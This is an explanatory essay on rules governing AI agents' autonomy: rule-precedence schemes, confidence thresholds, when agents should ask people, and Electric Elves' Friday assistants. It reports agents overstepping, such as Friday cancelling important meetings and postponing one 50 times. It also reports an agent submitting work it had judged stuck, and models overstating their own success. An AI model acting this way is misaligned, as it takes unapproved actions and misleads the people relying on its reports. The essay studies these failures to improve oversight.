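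Once a system has both allow and never rules, its autonomy rules can contradict each other. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes KAoS, a system whose policies can permit, forbid or require actions. In the paper's example, one policy lets an agent communicate with anyone in a group, and a later policy forbids it to communicate with one member. KAoS also looks for conflicts between a policy that requires an action and one that forbids it. TRAC's autonomy rules could not express this kind of conflict.

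### Which rule should win?

A precedence scheme settles such conflicts because it sets in advance which rule prevails. Myers and Morley cite Lupu and Sloman's (1999) work on managing distributed computer systems, which used explicit priorities and also favored negative rules over positive ones and specific rules over general ones. Current agents often apply the most restrictive rule or the first matching rule in a list.

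The email assistant can show how these schemes differ. Its owner has a rule to ask before sending anything outside the company, and later adds an allow rule for scheduling replies to one long-standing client. Months afterwards the company enters a legal dispute, and the owner adds a never rule against all outside mail until it is over. Consider what happens when the client asks to move Thursday's meeting, before the dispute and during it:

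| Scheme | Before the dispute | During the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | Send | Block |
| Explicit priority | Depends on the numbers | Depends on the numbers |
| Negative over positive | Unsettled | Block |
| More specific over more general | Send | Send |
| Most restrictive | Ask | Block |
| First match, oldest rule first | Ask | Ask |

Explicit priorities give the right result in both cases if the owner numbers the rules 1, 2 and 3 in the order of writing. But each number has to be right relative to all the others. Suppose the owner gave the rule against permanent deletion a priority of 8. After a full mailbox bounces a client's message, the owner adds an allow rule for freeing up space and gives it a 9, which lets the assistant empty the trash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions in the programs that run agents, describes priorities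 as "flexible; easy to misorder". KAoS combines priority numbers with the time of the last update, favouring newer policies. Recency alone would also give the right results in the table, but if the owner wrote an allow rule for a new client during the dispute, that rule would override the ban.

Preferring negative rules makes it easy to withdraw a permission, since a new ban overrides any older allow rule that conflicts with it. But it also means the owner can't use an allow rule to make an exception to a ban. To let the assistant permanently delete expired login codes, for example, the owner has to rewrite the ban. The scheme was designed for rules that either permit or forbid, so it doesn't settle a conflict between an allow rule and an ask rule.

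Preferring specific rules handles exceptions well, so the client gets a prompt reply before the dispute. It fails during the dispute because the old exception is narrower than the new ban, so it overrides the ban. *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2008) describes a remedy in a system called Ponder2. An administrator can mark a policy as "final" so that it overrides ordinary policies, however specific they are. If two final policies conflict, the more general one wins. The owner could block the reply to the client by marking the ban as final, but would have to remember to do so.

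Specificity can also be hard to judge. Ponder2 arranges people and devices in a hierarchy and counts the steps between them through each policy. The fewer the steps, the more specific the policy. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a doctoral student wants to use a colour printer. The student and the printer each belong to two groups, which makes four routes between them, and the department has six policies about printing. Ponder2 finds the winning policy on each route and refuses if any of the four results is negative. All four are positive, so the student can print, but a scheme that always preferred negative rules would refuse because two of the policies forbid it. An administrator could work this out on paper, but doing so is a lot to ask of someone setting up an email assistant.

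The most restrictive scheme is much easier to predict. It ranks the settings allow < ask < never and applies the highest one among all the rules that match. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and once a rule covers an action, adding another can never give the agent more freedom to take it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a permission system that works this way and asks the user when no rule matches. Joshi likewise recommends that the strongest refusal win and that no later step turn a refusal or an ask rule into permission. This takes some care to implement, and Joshi's own program did not always check prohibitions first.

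The drawback is needless questions and refusals. In the table, the assistant keeps asking about the client's scheduling replies even though the owner has given permission. Broad tool labels make this worse. Yan's system uses a language model to label each tool by what it can do in general, without looking at the particular call. A mail tool that can both move and delete messages could carry a deletion label, and the owner's "never" rule on deletion would then stop the assistant from filing newsletters.

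In first-match schemes, the order of the list determines which rule applies. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, gives earlier rules precedence. People tend to add new rules at the bottom, where an older, broader rule can prevent them from ever taking effect. In the table, the original ask rule settles both cases, so neither the exception nor the ban has any effect. Reversing the list would fix this example but would let any new allow rule override an old ban. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) checks fixed safety limits and any prohibitions for the current run before it goes through the ordinary rules in order, so a broad allow rule can't override a restriction written for one task.

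When KAoS can't determine which of two overlapping policies takes precedence, it shows both to the administrator and offers to remove one, change their priorities, or narrow one so that they no longer overlap. Jung and colleagues were also developing an option to split a policy, so that the overlapping part could have its own priority. With a similar check, the email assistant would ask its owner, when they write the ban, whether to keep the client's exception. The owner would answer one question per overlap, while already thinking about the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a related check that runs while a program translates written policies into enforceable rules. It accepts a rule only if no other rule requires a contradictory status for the same tool. Checks made in advance can't find every conflict, because some depend on circumstances, such as whether a truck is busy.

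### When the rules block everything

Rules that don't contradict each other can still leave an agent with nothing to do. Jung and colleagues give the example of one policy that forbids communication within a group and another that forbids its members from communicating with outsiders. The policies don't overlap, so a search for conflicts finds nothing, yet together they prevent the group's members from communicating at all. They hoped that KAoS would eventually warn administrators about such combinations. The email assistant's owner could make a similar mistake by forbidding the assistant to delete messages permanently or move them out of the mailbox. Each rule protects the owner's mail, but when the mailbox is full, the assistant has no way to make space.

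Ask rules have the same effect when nobody is there to answer. An agent that starts work on a schedule may send an approval request at three in the morning and wait indefinitely. Joshi recommends that an unattended agent immediately refuse anything that would need approval and record that nobody was present, which makes an ask rule work as a never rule overnight. If the assistant sends invoices to clients every night, its owner needs an allow rule for them, and under the most restrictive scheme must also exempt them from the general rule about outside mail.

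The information in a refusal affects what the agent tries next. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds, so the message should identify who or what refused and state that the action did not happen. *NOMOS* returns the rule and the policy sentence behind it so that the agent can plan around the restriction. An explanation can help an agent find an acceptable alternative, but it could also expose a gap in the rules.

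TIGER's agents have finite plan libraries and stop when they run out of applicable plans. An agent built on a language model has no such library and can keep generating new attempts. Joshi suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals but doesn't specify how many, because a low limit could stop the agent just before it found a permitted way to finish the task.

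## How far can a rule make up for an agent's limited competence?

Blocking an action prevents an agent from doing it badly, but doesn't make the agent better at it. In designing TRAC, Myers and Morley assumed that agents could do their whole job unaided, yet they wrote that "considerations beyond the reasoning capabilities of the agent" should sometimes decide what it does. These claims are consistent if the agents can carry out every plan in their library but don't always choose the right one. For example, a truck's agent may be able to survey a bridge or leave it for another job, but have no way to work out that the bridge is the only route to a hospital.

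TRAC's rules act on that choice. Let P be every way of filling in the applicable plans, v(p) the value of the outcome if the agent carries out plan p, and p₀ the plan it would choose without rules. The most that any set of rules can gain is then

max{v(p) : p ∈ P} − v(p₀)

If the agent would choose the best plan anyway, no rule can improve the result. If every plan is poor, the best rule stops the agent, and somebody else has to do the work.

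A permission requirement provides some of this gain only when the supervisor refuses. If the supervisor agrees, the agent does what it would have done anyway, a little later. With a consultation requirement, the gain comes from the supervisor's answer, such as a better site for the staging base. A strategy preference can give the agent the supervisor's knowledge in advance, but only for situations the supervisor foresaw. Similarly, if the email assistant writes poor German, a rule to ask before sending German letters saves the owner some embarrassment, but the owner then has to fix the letters.

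### What an agent can do and what it may do

KAoS, the policy system that Jung and colleagues describe, treats skill and permission as separate dimensions. The first covers what an agent can do. Of all the actions the system has terms for, some are possible in the current situation, and the agent is capable of some of those. Its capability depends on its ability, meaning its own knowledge and skills, and on its resources, meaning everything else it can draw on. The second dimension covers what the agent may or must do, which people set through four types of policy:

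| Policy type | Effect |
|---|---|
| Positive authorisation (A+) | Permits an action |
| Negative authorisation (A−) | Forbids an action |
| Positive obligation (O+) | Requires an action |
| Negative obligation (O−) | Waives a requirement to act |

The email assistant's allow and never rules correspond to A+ and A− in KAoS. KAoS has no separate type for an ask rule, but an obligation can have a trigger. The owner could therefore require the assistant to get approval whenever it is about to write to a client.

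Adding or removing an authorisation changes what the agent may do, but not how skilled it is. Jung and colleagues want agents to be permitted only the actions they can probably achieve. They compare an unsophisticated agent with unlimited freedom to a child alone in city streets at rush hour. They also warn that too many constraints can keep a capable agent from reaching its potential. They aim for a "sweet spot" between the convenience of delegating everything and the comfort of keeping back whatever the system can't be trusted to do adequately.

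An ask rule extends what gets done by bringing in the person. KAoS distinguishes actions an agent can achieve independently from those it can achieve only jointly. The assistant has no record of whether its owner would take a call at seven in the morning, but the two can settle the client's meeting together. Jung and colleagues list outside help as one of four ways to widen an agent's range, along with removing obstacles in its environment, giving it more permissions and relieving it of other obligations. The last helps because obligations use up resources, so an agent that must report every step has less capacity left for the job.

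Dividing actions into those an agent can and cannot do describes its skill only crudely. An assistant that misjudges one message in five hundred is good at handling mail by ordinary standards, but its owner may still not want it to delete anything permanently. A rule for such cases needs some measure of how likely the agent is to be right.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold lets an agent act alone only when its estimated chance of being right is high enough. It is therefore a rule about competence, and it can let the agent take one action alone but not another of the same kind. An early example is the "do-it" threshold that Maes and Kozierok let users set.

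Maes developed the idea in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, Maes saw two problems for such assistants, competence (how an agent acquires the knowledge to help) and trust (how the user comes to feel comfortable delegating). An agent that sorts mail by user-written rules depends on the user for its competence. Maes's agents instead learned from watching the user, from feedback, from explicit instructions and from other agents. The same "do-it" threshold could therefore let more actions through as the agent gained experience.

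Maes and Kozierok's agents calculated confidence from the N most similar situations in their memory (five, for example):

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/N

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest past situation in which the user took the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the closest one in which the user did something else. There are n₁ nearby situations of the first kind and n₂ of the second. Suppose a new message resembles four that the user archived, the closest at a distance of 0.4, and one that the user deleted, at a distance of 1. The agent's confidence that the user will archive the message is (1 − 0.1/1) × 5/5 = 0.9.

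This 0.9 measures resemblance, and the formula doesn't ensure that an agent with that confidence is right nine times out of ten. A user therefore needs the agent's track record to choose a sensible threshold. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing users the right and wrong predictions with the confidence of each. They tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems from simulated users. The agents learned to predict mostly correctly. Their confidence was usually high when they were right and nearly always low when they were wrong, so a user could easily set a threshold between the two groups. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

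Horvitz's LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook, estimated from the text of each email the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. The version he described in 1999 learned initially from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. Users could set the two thresholds that separated these responses, or enter how good or bad each outcome was and have the program calculate them.

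Both programs estimated what the user wanted. For archiving a message or opening a calendar, that is almost the same as estimating whether the action is right. But a programming agent can understand a request perfectly and still write a faulty patch, so its confidence estimate has to account for its own skill as well.

### Where should the threshold be?

Horvitz derived the threshold from expected utility, which is the average value of an option when each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Let p be the probability that an action is right, G the gain from a right action compared with doing nothing, and L the loss from a wrong one. Acting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, and doing nothing has a value of 0. The two are equal when

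p* = L / (G + L)

and the agent should act only if p is above p*.

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a correct reply to a client gains 1 and a wrong one costs 9. The expected value of sending a reply is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive when p is above 0.9. The threshold depends on the stakes alone, so a single figure won't suit every action. If misfiling a newsletter costs only 1, the assistant should file it whenever p is above 0.5. If a wrong deletion costs 99, the threshold is 0.99. Horvitz also expected thresholds to change with the user's situation. A rushed user loses more when the agent fails to help, which lowers the threshold, while an unwanted action bothers someone deep in another task more, which raises it.

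Now let the assistant ask its owner, at a cost of 0.2 for the interruption. If the owner always answers correctly, good replies go out and bad ones don't, so asking has an expected value of p − 0.2. This beats doing nothing when p is above 0.2. Acting alone beats asking when

10p − 9 > p − 0.2, or p > 8.8/9 ≈ 0.978

Having a reliable owner raises the standard for acting alone from 0.9 to 0.978, because the assistant now has a better alternative than doing nothing.

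Owners make mistakes too. Suppose this one approves every good reply but also wrongly approves 40% of the bad ones. The expected value of asking falls to

p − 0.4 × 9(1 − p) − 0.2 = 4.6p − 3.8

This beats doing nothing only when p is above 3.8/4.6 ≈ 0.826, and acting alone beats it when p is above 5.2/5.4 ≈ 0.963.

| Owner's answers | Do nothing | Ask | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | p below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.978 | p above 0.978 |
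| Approves 40% of bad replies | p below 0.826 | 0.826 to 0.963 | p above 0.963 |

Most of the change is at low confidence, because a careless approval does the most damage when the assistant is probably wrong. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.3 on average with the reliable owner and −1.5 with the fallible one. If the owner approved more than about 78% of the bad replies, asking would never be the best option at any level of confidence.

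The cost of asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies one person supervising several agents, where each interruption takes attention from the others. The best choice for one agent then depends on whether the person is free and what the other agents need. With the reliable owner, raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.6 shrinks the range for asking to between 0.6 and 0.933, and at a cost of 0.9 the range disappears. A fixed threshold can't adjust to such changes during the day. The paper cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which, when staffing is tight, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to staff.

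### What if the agent's confidence is wrong?

All these thresholds depend on p being accurate. Suppose the assistant reports a confidence just above 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time. Under the simple rule it sends every reply and loses an average of 2 on each, since 10 × 0.7 − 9 = −2. If it can ask, it does so under both rows of the table. Asking the reliable owner turns the loss into an average gain of 0.5, but asking the fallible owner still loses 0.58 on average, so in that case the assistant would do better to send nothing.

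Language-model agents have made larger errors than this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to large codebases. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, before the work began or after reading the finished patch.

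| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. All three models discriminated slightly better before seeing the patch than after, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer.

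Users can correct for an agent's poor calibration more easily than for its poor discrimination. If an agent's estimates of its chance of success are too high but in the right order, the user can raise the threshold, or a program can correct the estimates from past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it couldn't make the model better at telling good patches from bad ones. After the correction, most of its estimates would presumably be near its 35% success rate, so a rule requiring 90% would almost never let it act.

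Two more assistants are each right 70% of the time but differ in discrimination, the ability to tell right replies from wrong ones. The first gives every reply the same confidence, so any threshold lets through either all of them, at an average loss of 2 per reply, or none. The second separates its replies into two equal groups, one right 98% of the time and the other 42%. Its owner can let it send only the first group, for an average gain of 0.8 per reply sent.

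A user might instead tell the agent to stop and ask when its confidence falls. Kaddour and colleagues checked estimates of success at three points during the work and found that confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. It fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the rule would produce many questions without identifying the runs that would fail. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked somewhat better, but across the models, 45% of failed patches still got an estimate of at least 70%, down from 72% of failed patches without that instruction.

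### Do agents ask when they should?

A person's answer can help an agent a great deal when the agent has the skill for a task but lacks some information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. A language model played the human and supplied each piece only when the agent asked about it. In one database task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in motor races but isn't told how short a quick stop is.

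Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could pass at most 5% of the time without asking. The results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each, were:

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
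| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The models passed between 67% and 85% of the software tasks when they had all the information, but less than 10% when they had to ask for what was missing. The agents could do the work and could ask someone who had the answers, but they mostly guessed. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

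The timing of questions also limits what a rule can achieve. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not look at the database, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. A rule to ask all questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps. The rule has to apply during the work, and the user can't say in advance where a gap will turn up.

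An agent also needs to notice when it should not go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because a single detail has changed, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record. An agent must handle both versions correctly to score, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random can't exceed 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Success at the ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to success at stopping, so it is risky for a user to loosen rules just because a new model is better at the work.

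Some agents recognised the problem too late. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, an agent might cancel, find no suitable seat, and then report that the rebooking had failed. An ask rule for every action that changes something would have made the agent ask before cancelling, however confident it was. But the traveller, having just requested the cancellation, would probably approve it without knowing that the next flight has no window seats. A better rule would be a strategy preference that makes the agent confirm a window seat is available before it cancels. This works because the agent can already look up seats and only does things in the wrong order.

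The makers of several tested models have since released stronger ones. Training can also improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

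### Better estimates of confidence

An agent's confidence is harder to estimate than confidence in a single answer because agents work in many steps. If an agent is right 99% of the time at each of 20 independent steps, it completes all 20 correctly only 82% of the time. The task would then fall below a threshold of 0.9 even though every step passes it. A user who sets a threshold therefore needs to know whether it applies to steps or to whole tasks.

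Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate confidence from an agent's entire run, because errors accumulate and outside tools add uncertainty. Their method feeds measurements from throughout the run into a simple statistical model, and it improved calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from a model's internal activity, which worked better than measures based on its output. They tested three fairly small models on command-line, database and Python tasks. A person using a commercial agent usually can't see inside the model, so the maker would have to supply such an estimate before anyone could write a rule that uses it.

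Another approach is to train the agent to state its confidence more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched the eventual outcome, and they learned to tell earlier in a run which tasks they would fail. In the main test environment, a set of text-based household tasks, the agents got better at telling hard tasks from easy ones, but not at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A user who knows the agent well can already separate some of the hard tasks from the easy ones with an ordinary rule that requires approval for the kinds of task it tends to fail. Neither the rule nor the training would catch a bad attempt at a task the agent usually does well.

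*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the reasoning behind Horvitz's threshold to a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The weaker model updates its estimate of success as it works and hands over when doing so has higher expected utility than continuing. The paper proves that the method's performance depends on the calibration of those estimates, and the method fails in its simulations when calibration is poor. An agent therefore needs accurate confidence even when it defers to a stronger model instead of a person.

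### When is an ask rule worth its cost?

A user who can't rely on the agent's confidence can still write a rule for a whole class of actions. Let q be the share of bad actions that the person approves and c the cost of asking. If the person approves all the good actions, then asking is better than letting the agent act alone when

L(1 − p)(1 − q) > c

The left side is the average loss that the question prevents. It is small if the agent rarely errs in that class or if the person misses most of its errors.

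To estimate 1 − p, the person has to know where the agent fails. If the assistant misjudges one message in five hundred, its owner is reliable, and the burden of each question is 0.2 times the gain from a right deletion, a rule to ask before every permanent deletion is worthwhile only if a wrong deletion does more than 0.2/0.002 = 100 times as much harm as a right one does good. Losing a contract easily does that much harm, so the owner needs only a rough idea of the error rate. For smaller losses, the owner would need a record of the agent's mistakes. Maes and Kozierok's agents kept a list of their automated actions that could serve as one.

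The rule must also be written in terms that pick out the messages where the errors occur. Suppose all the misjudged messages are scanned letters, which make up one message in twenty. The error rate among scanned letters is then 4%, and a rule that covers only them is worthwhile once the loss from a wrong deletion exceeds 5. It catches the same errors as a rule that covers every message, with a twentieth of the questions. But if the errors come from misreading sarcasm, the mail program has no label for the messages that contain it, so the owner has to choose between being asked about everything and accepting the errors.

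Finally, the person's answer has to be better than the agent's. The owner of the email assistant can judge whether a client will mind a change of date. Someone who has delegated programming because they can't program is much less able to judge a command, and their q may be close to 1. Such a person gains more from rules that make L smaller. When LookOut couldn't identify a meeting's date, it did something similar by opening the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing the day. A rule that lets an agent move files to the trash but never empty it also limits the damage, even when neither the agent nor its user can tell which files matter.

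## Should the agent decide for itself when to hand a decision over?

An ask rule settles in advance which decisions go to the person. In the main rival design, the agent works out each time whether it or somebody else should decide. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) compares the two designs as user-based and agent-based autonomy. The paper brought together Karen Myers, who had co-developed the user-based TRAC, and Milind Tambe, who had worked on the agent-based Electric Elves, a team of office assistants at the University of Southern California.

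In user-based autonomy, the person's rules determine who decides. In agent-based autonomy, the agent compares the likely results of deciding alone with those of handing the decision to each person or agent who could make it. To do this, it needs to estimate how good each one's decision would be, how soon it would come, and how much harm the delay would do.

Suppose a client emails at half past two, asking to move a three o'clock call. Under the owner's ask rule, the email assistant holds its reply until the owner approves, whether the owner is at a desk or on a plane. An assistant that decides for itself when to ask would check with an owner at a desk. If the owner was on a plane, it would probably answer the client without asking, because the call would be over before the owner could reply.

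### The office assistants called Friday

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that ten members of a research group at the Information Sciences Institute used heavily from June to December 2000. Each had an agent called Friday, which ran around the clock. Friday rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give talks, ordered lunch and posted its user's location on a web page. It could reach the user through a dialog box on a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

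Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew but might not answer, which kept the other people waiting in the meeting room. Friday could guess from the user's location, but if it guessed wrong, it could cancel a meeting the user was about to attend.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program called C4.5 used the answers to build two decision trees, or branching series of tests. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether to consult the user.

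Early tests went well, but when Friday had learned to consult its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people at the meeting waited too. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. They then ran the system continuously, and it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
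- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The agent that postponed a meeting 50 times was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not include earlier postponements or the nuisance to everyone else. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might eventually have learned to handle such cases, but only from a very large amount of data.

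A user could easily have written the rule that led the agent to cancel the research meeting, which was to ask and then act alone if no answer came within five minutes. The mistake was applying the same rule to decisions with very different stakes.

### Ask, wait, postpone, act

The second version of Friday planned what to do if nobody answered. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for changing arrangements with other people, for example by postponing a meeting. A number in brackets sets a time limit, so the five-minute rule is H(5)A, and HDHA means to ask, postpone, ask again and then act. The sequence ends as soon as somebody makes the decision.

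To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each. Let P(t) be the probability density that an answer comes at time t, Q(t) the expected value of the decision made then, and W(t) the cost of having kept people waiting until then. The expected utility is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

taken over all the times at which an answer could come. If the agent asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, this becomes

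EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

A postponement reduces the cost of waiting but has a cost of its own. If the agent postpones the meeting by v minutes at time d, at a cost of C, then for any later answer it replaces W(t) with

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + C

The first term is the cost of waiting before the postponement. The bracketed expression is the cost of waiting after it, which starts low again because the new meeting time is not close yet.

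### One meeting, four strategies

Suppose a meeting is due to start and the user is still at a workstation, where Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer. Suppose also that a user who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to do so in each minute. The other numbers here are invented. The user's decision is worth 10 points. Keeping the others waiting for t minutes subtracts 0.4e^(0.4t) points, which is 0.4 at the start, about 3 after five minutes and 22 after ten, and stops rising after 15 minutes. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 7 points.

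Friday's own guess is worth 4 on average at an ordinary meeting, but −20 at a meeting with the division director, because wrongly cancelling that meeting does so much harm.

| Strategy | Ordinary meeting | Meeting with the director |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3.6 | −20.4 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −5.7 | −5.7 |
| Ask for 5 minutes, then act | 6.0 | −2.8 |
| Ask for 5 minutes, postpone by 15, ask for 15 more, then act | 5.4 | 5.0 |

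Under the five-minute rule at an ordinary meeting, the user answers in time with a probability of 63%, which contributes 6.3 from the decision less 0.7 for the waiting. In the remaining 37% of cases, Friday's guess is worth 4, but the other attendees' five-minute wait subtracts 3, so these cases add only 0.4. The total is 6.0. For the director's meeting, the same 37% of cases subtract 8.4, which makes the total negative.

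The five-minute rule is the best of the four for the ordinary meeting, and with these numbers, five minutes is almost exactly the best time for the agent to take the decision back. The rule does badly for the director's meeting, where postponing is worth the drawbacks because it gives the user time to answer before Friday has to guess.

More generally, Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in every setting and that no fixed number of postponements is always right. When the harm from waiting grows at a constant rate and the user is equally likely to answer at any moment, an agent that has asked should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. In their exponential model, postponing helped most when the chance of an answer was moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the user answers quickly or is unlikely to answer at all.

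The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different abilities and response times. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and wait. If the harm from waiting grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then act.

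### How Friday chose

Friday treated each meeting as a Markov decision process instead of calculating the value of every sequence separately. The process had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and any answer. The computed strategy could call for a different action when the user moved. Users who had left the workstation and could be reached only by handheld computer took an hour on average to answer, so an agent that had planned to wait for a reply might need to do something else.

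The calculation added value if a meeting took place, and more if the user was there. It subtracted value for postponements, for keeping people waiting and for contacting the user, deducting more for a phone message than for a dialog box. It assumed that any answer the user gave was right.

By the researchers' estimates, the advantage of asking before acting varied widely. For a small meeting when the user was an active participant and in the office, asking was worth 41.9 and acting alone was worth 14.8. For a large meeting when the user was a passive participant and away from the department, both were worth 14.6.

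Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and over 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. The group also chose its research speakers by auction, with the agents bidding for their users. The agents settled five of the seven auctions alone, and people settled the other two, which involved unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

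The new version never repeated the four serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members sent very few emails announcing delays because the agents did it for them. But users felt they had less privacy, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

This is good evidence that people could tolerate such agents, but weaker evidence that the agents decided well. The counts don't show how many of the postponements were right. The users were colleagues in a research group and included the system's designers, who knew how it worked and had an interest in its success. The researchers compared the new version with a learned one that had failed, not with rules that users had written.

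To prevent one mistake, the designers built what was effectively a "never" rule into the product. They assigned an infinite penalty to a fourth postponement, so Friday could never postpone a meeting 50 times, whatever the result of its other calculations.

### Could users overrule the calculation?

Users of Electric Elves could add hard constraints, which makes the system a hybrid of the two designs. Scerri and colleagues found that users sometimes wanted to be sure they would make a particular decision themselves. Users also often know things that the designer doesn't, such as how quickly they answer messages, but they probably can't express them as probabilities and rewards. So the researchers gave users a tool for writing constraints that forbid or require a situation or an action.

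Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask in certain situations, as an ask rule would. One constraint required Friday to hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees whether its user was coming.

The algorithm first avoids everything the user has forbidden, then meets as many of the user's requirements as it can, and only then maximises expected utility. Many small gains therefore cannot add up to outweigh a prohibition, whereas in TRAC's scoring system they could.

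If the constraints forbid every action in some state, Friday's algorithm also treats that state as forbidden and rules out any earlier action that might lead to it. TRAC doesn't do this, so its agents can reach a state where no action is allowed. Suppose the email assistant may neither delete messages permanently nor move them out of the mailbox. A planner like Friday's, with a model of how the mailbox fills up, would stop accepting large files before the mailbox ran out of space.

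The researchers proved that an agent following this algorithm never breaks a prohibition if its model contains a way to avoid doing so. The proof concerns the states and probabilities in the model, which may be wrong. If Friday places its user in the office when the user is at home, it will apply the office constraints.

The researchers measured the effect of the constraints by combining those of all the users, ten distinct ones in total, and applying them to a single meeting. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly its square root. Computing a strategy took 28% less time, and 53% less in the largest version they tried.

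A vast number of strategies still remained. No single user could or would provide ten constraints, so the agent still had to work out most of its behaviour. This suggests a sensible division of labour, in which users write the few rules they care about and the agent calculates the rest.

### Kaa: changing the rules themselves

Friday's users set fixed limits, and the agent calculated within them. *Kaa* (2005) describes a system that can also adjust the limits. Kaa extends the KAoS policy system and works out which changes to an agent's autonomy, if any, would help in a given context. It combines KAoS's formal vocabulary for agents and actions with influence diagrams. The developers demonstrated it in research for the US Office of Naval Research on clearing mines with teams of people and robots.

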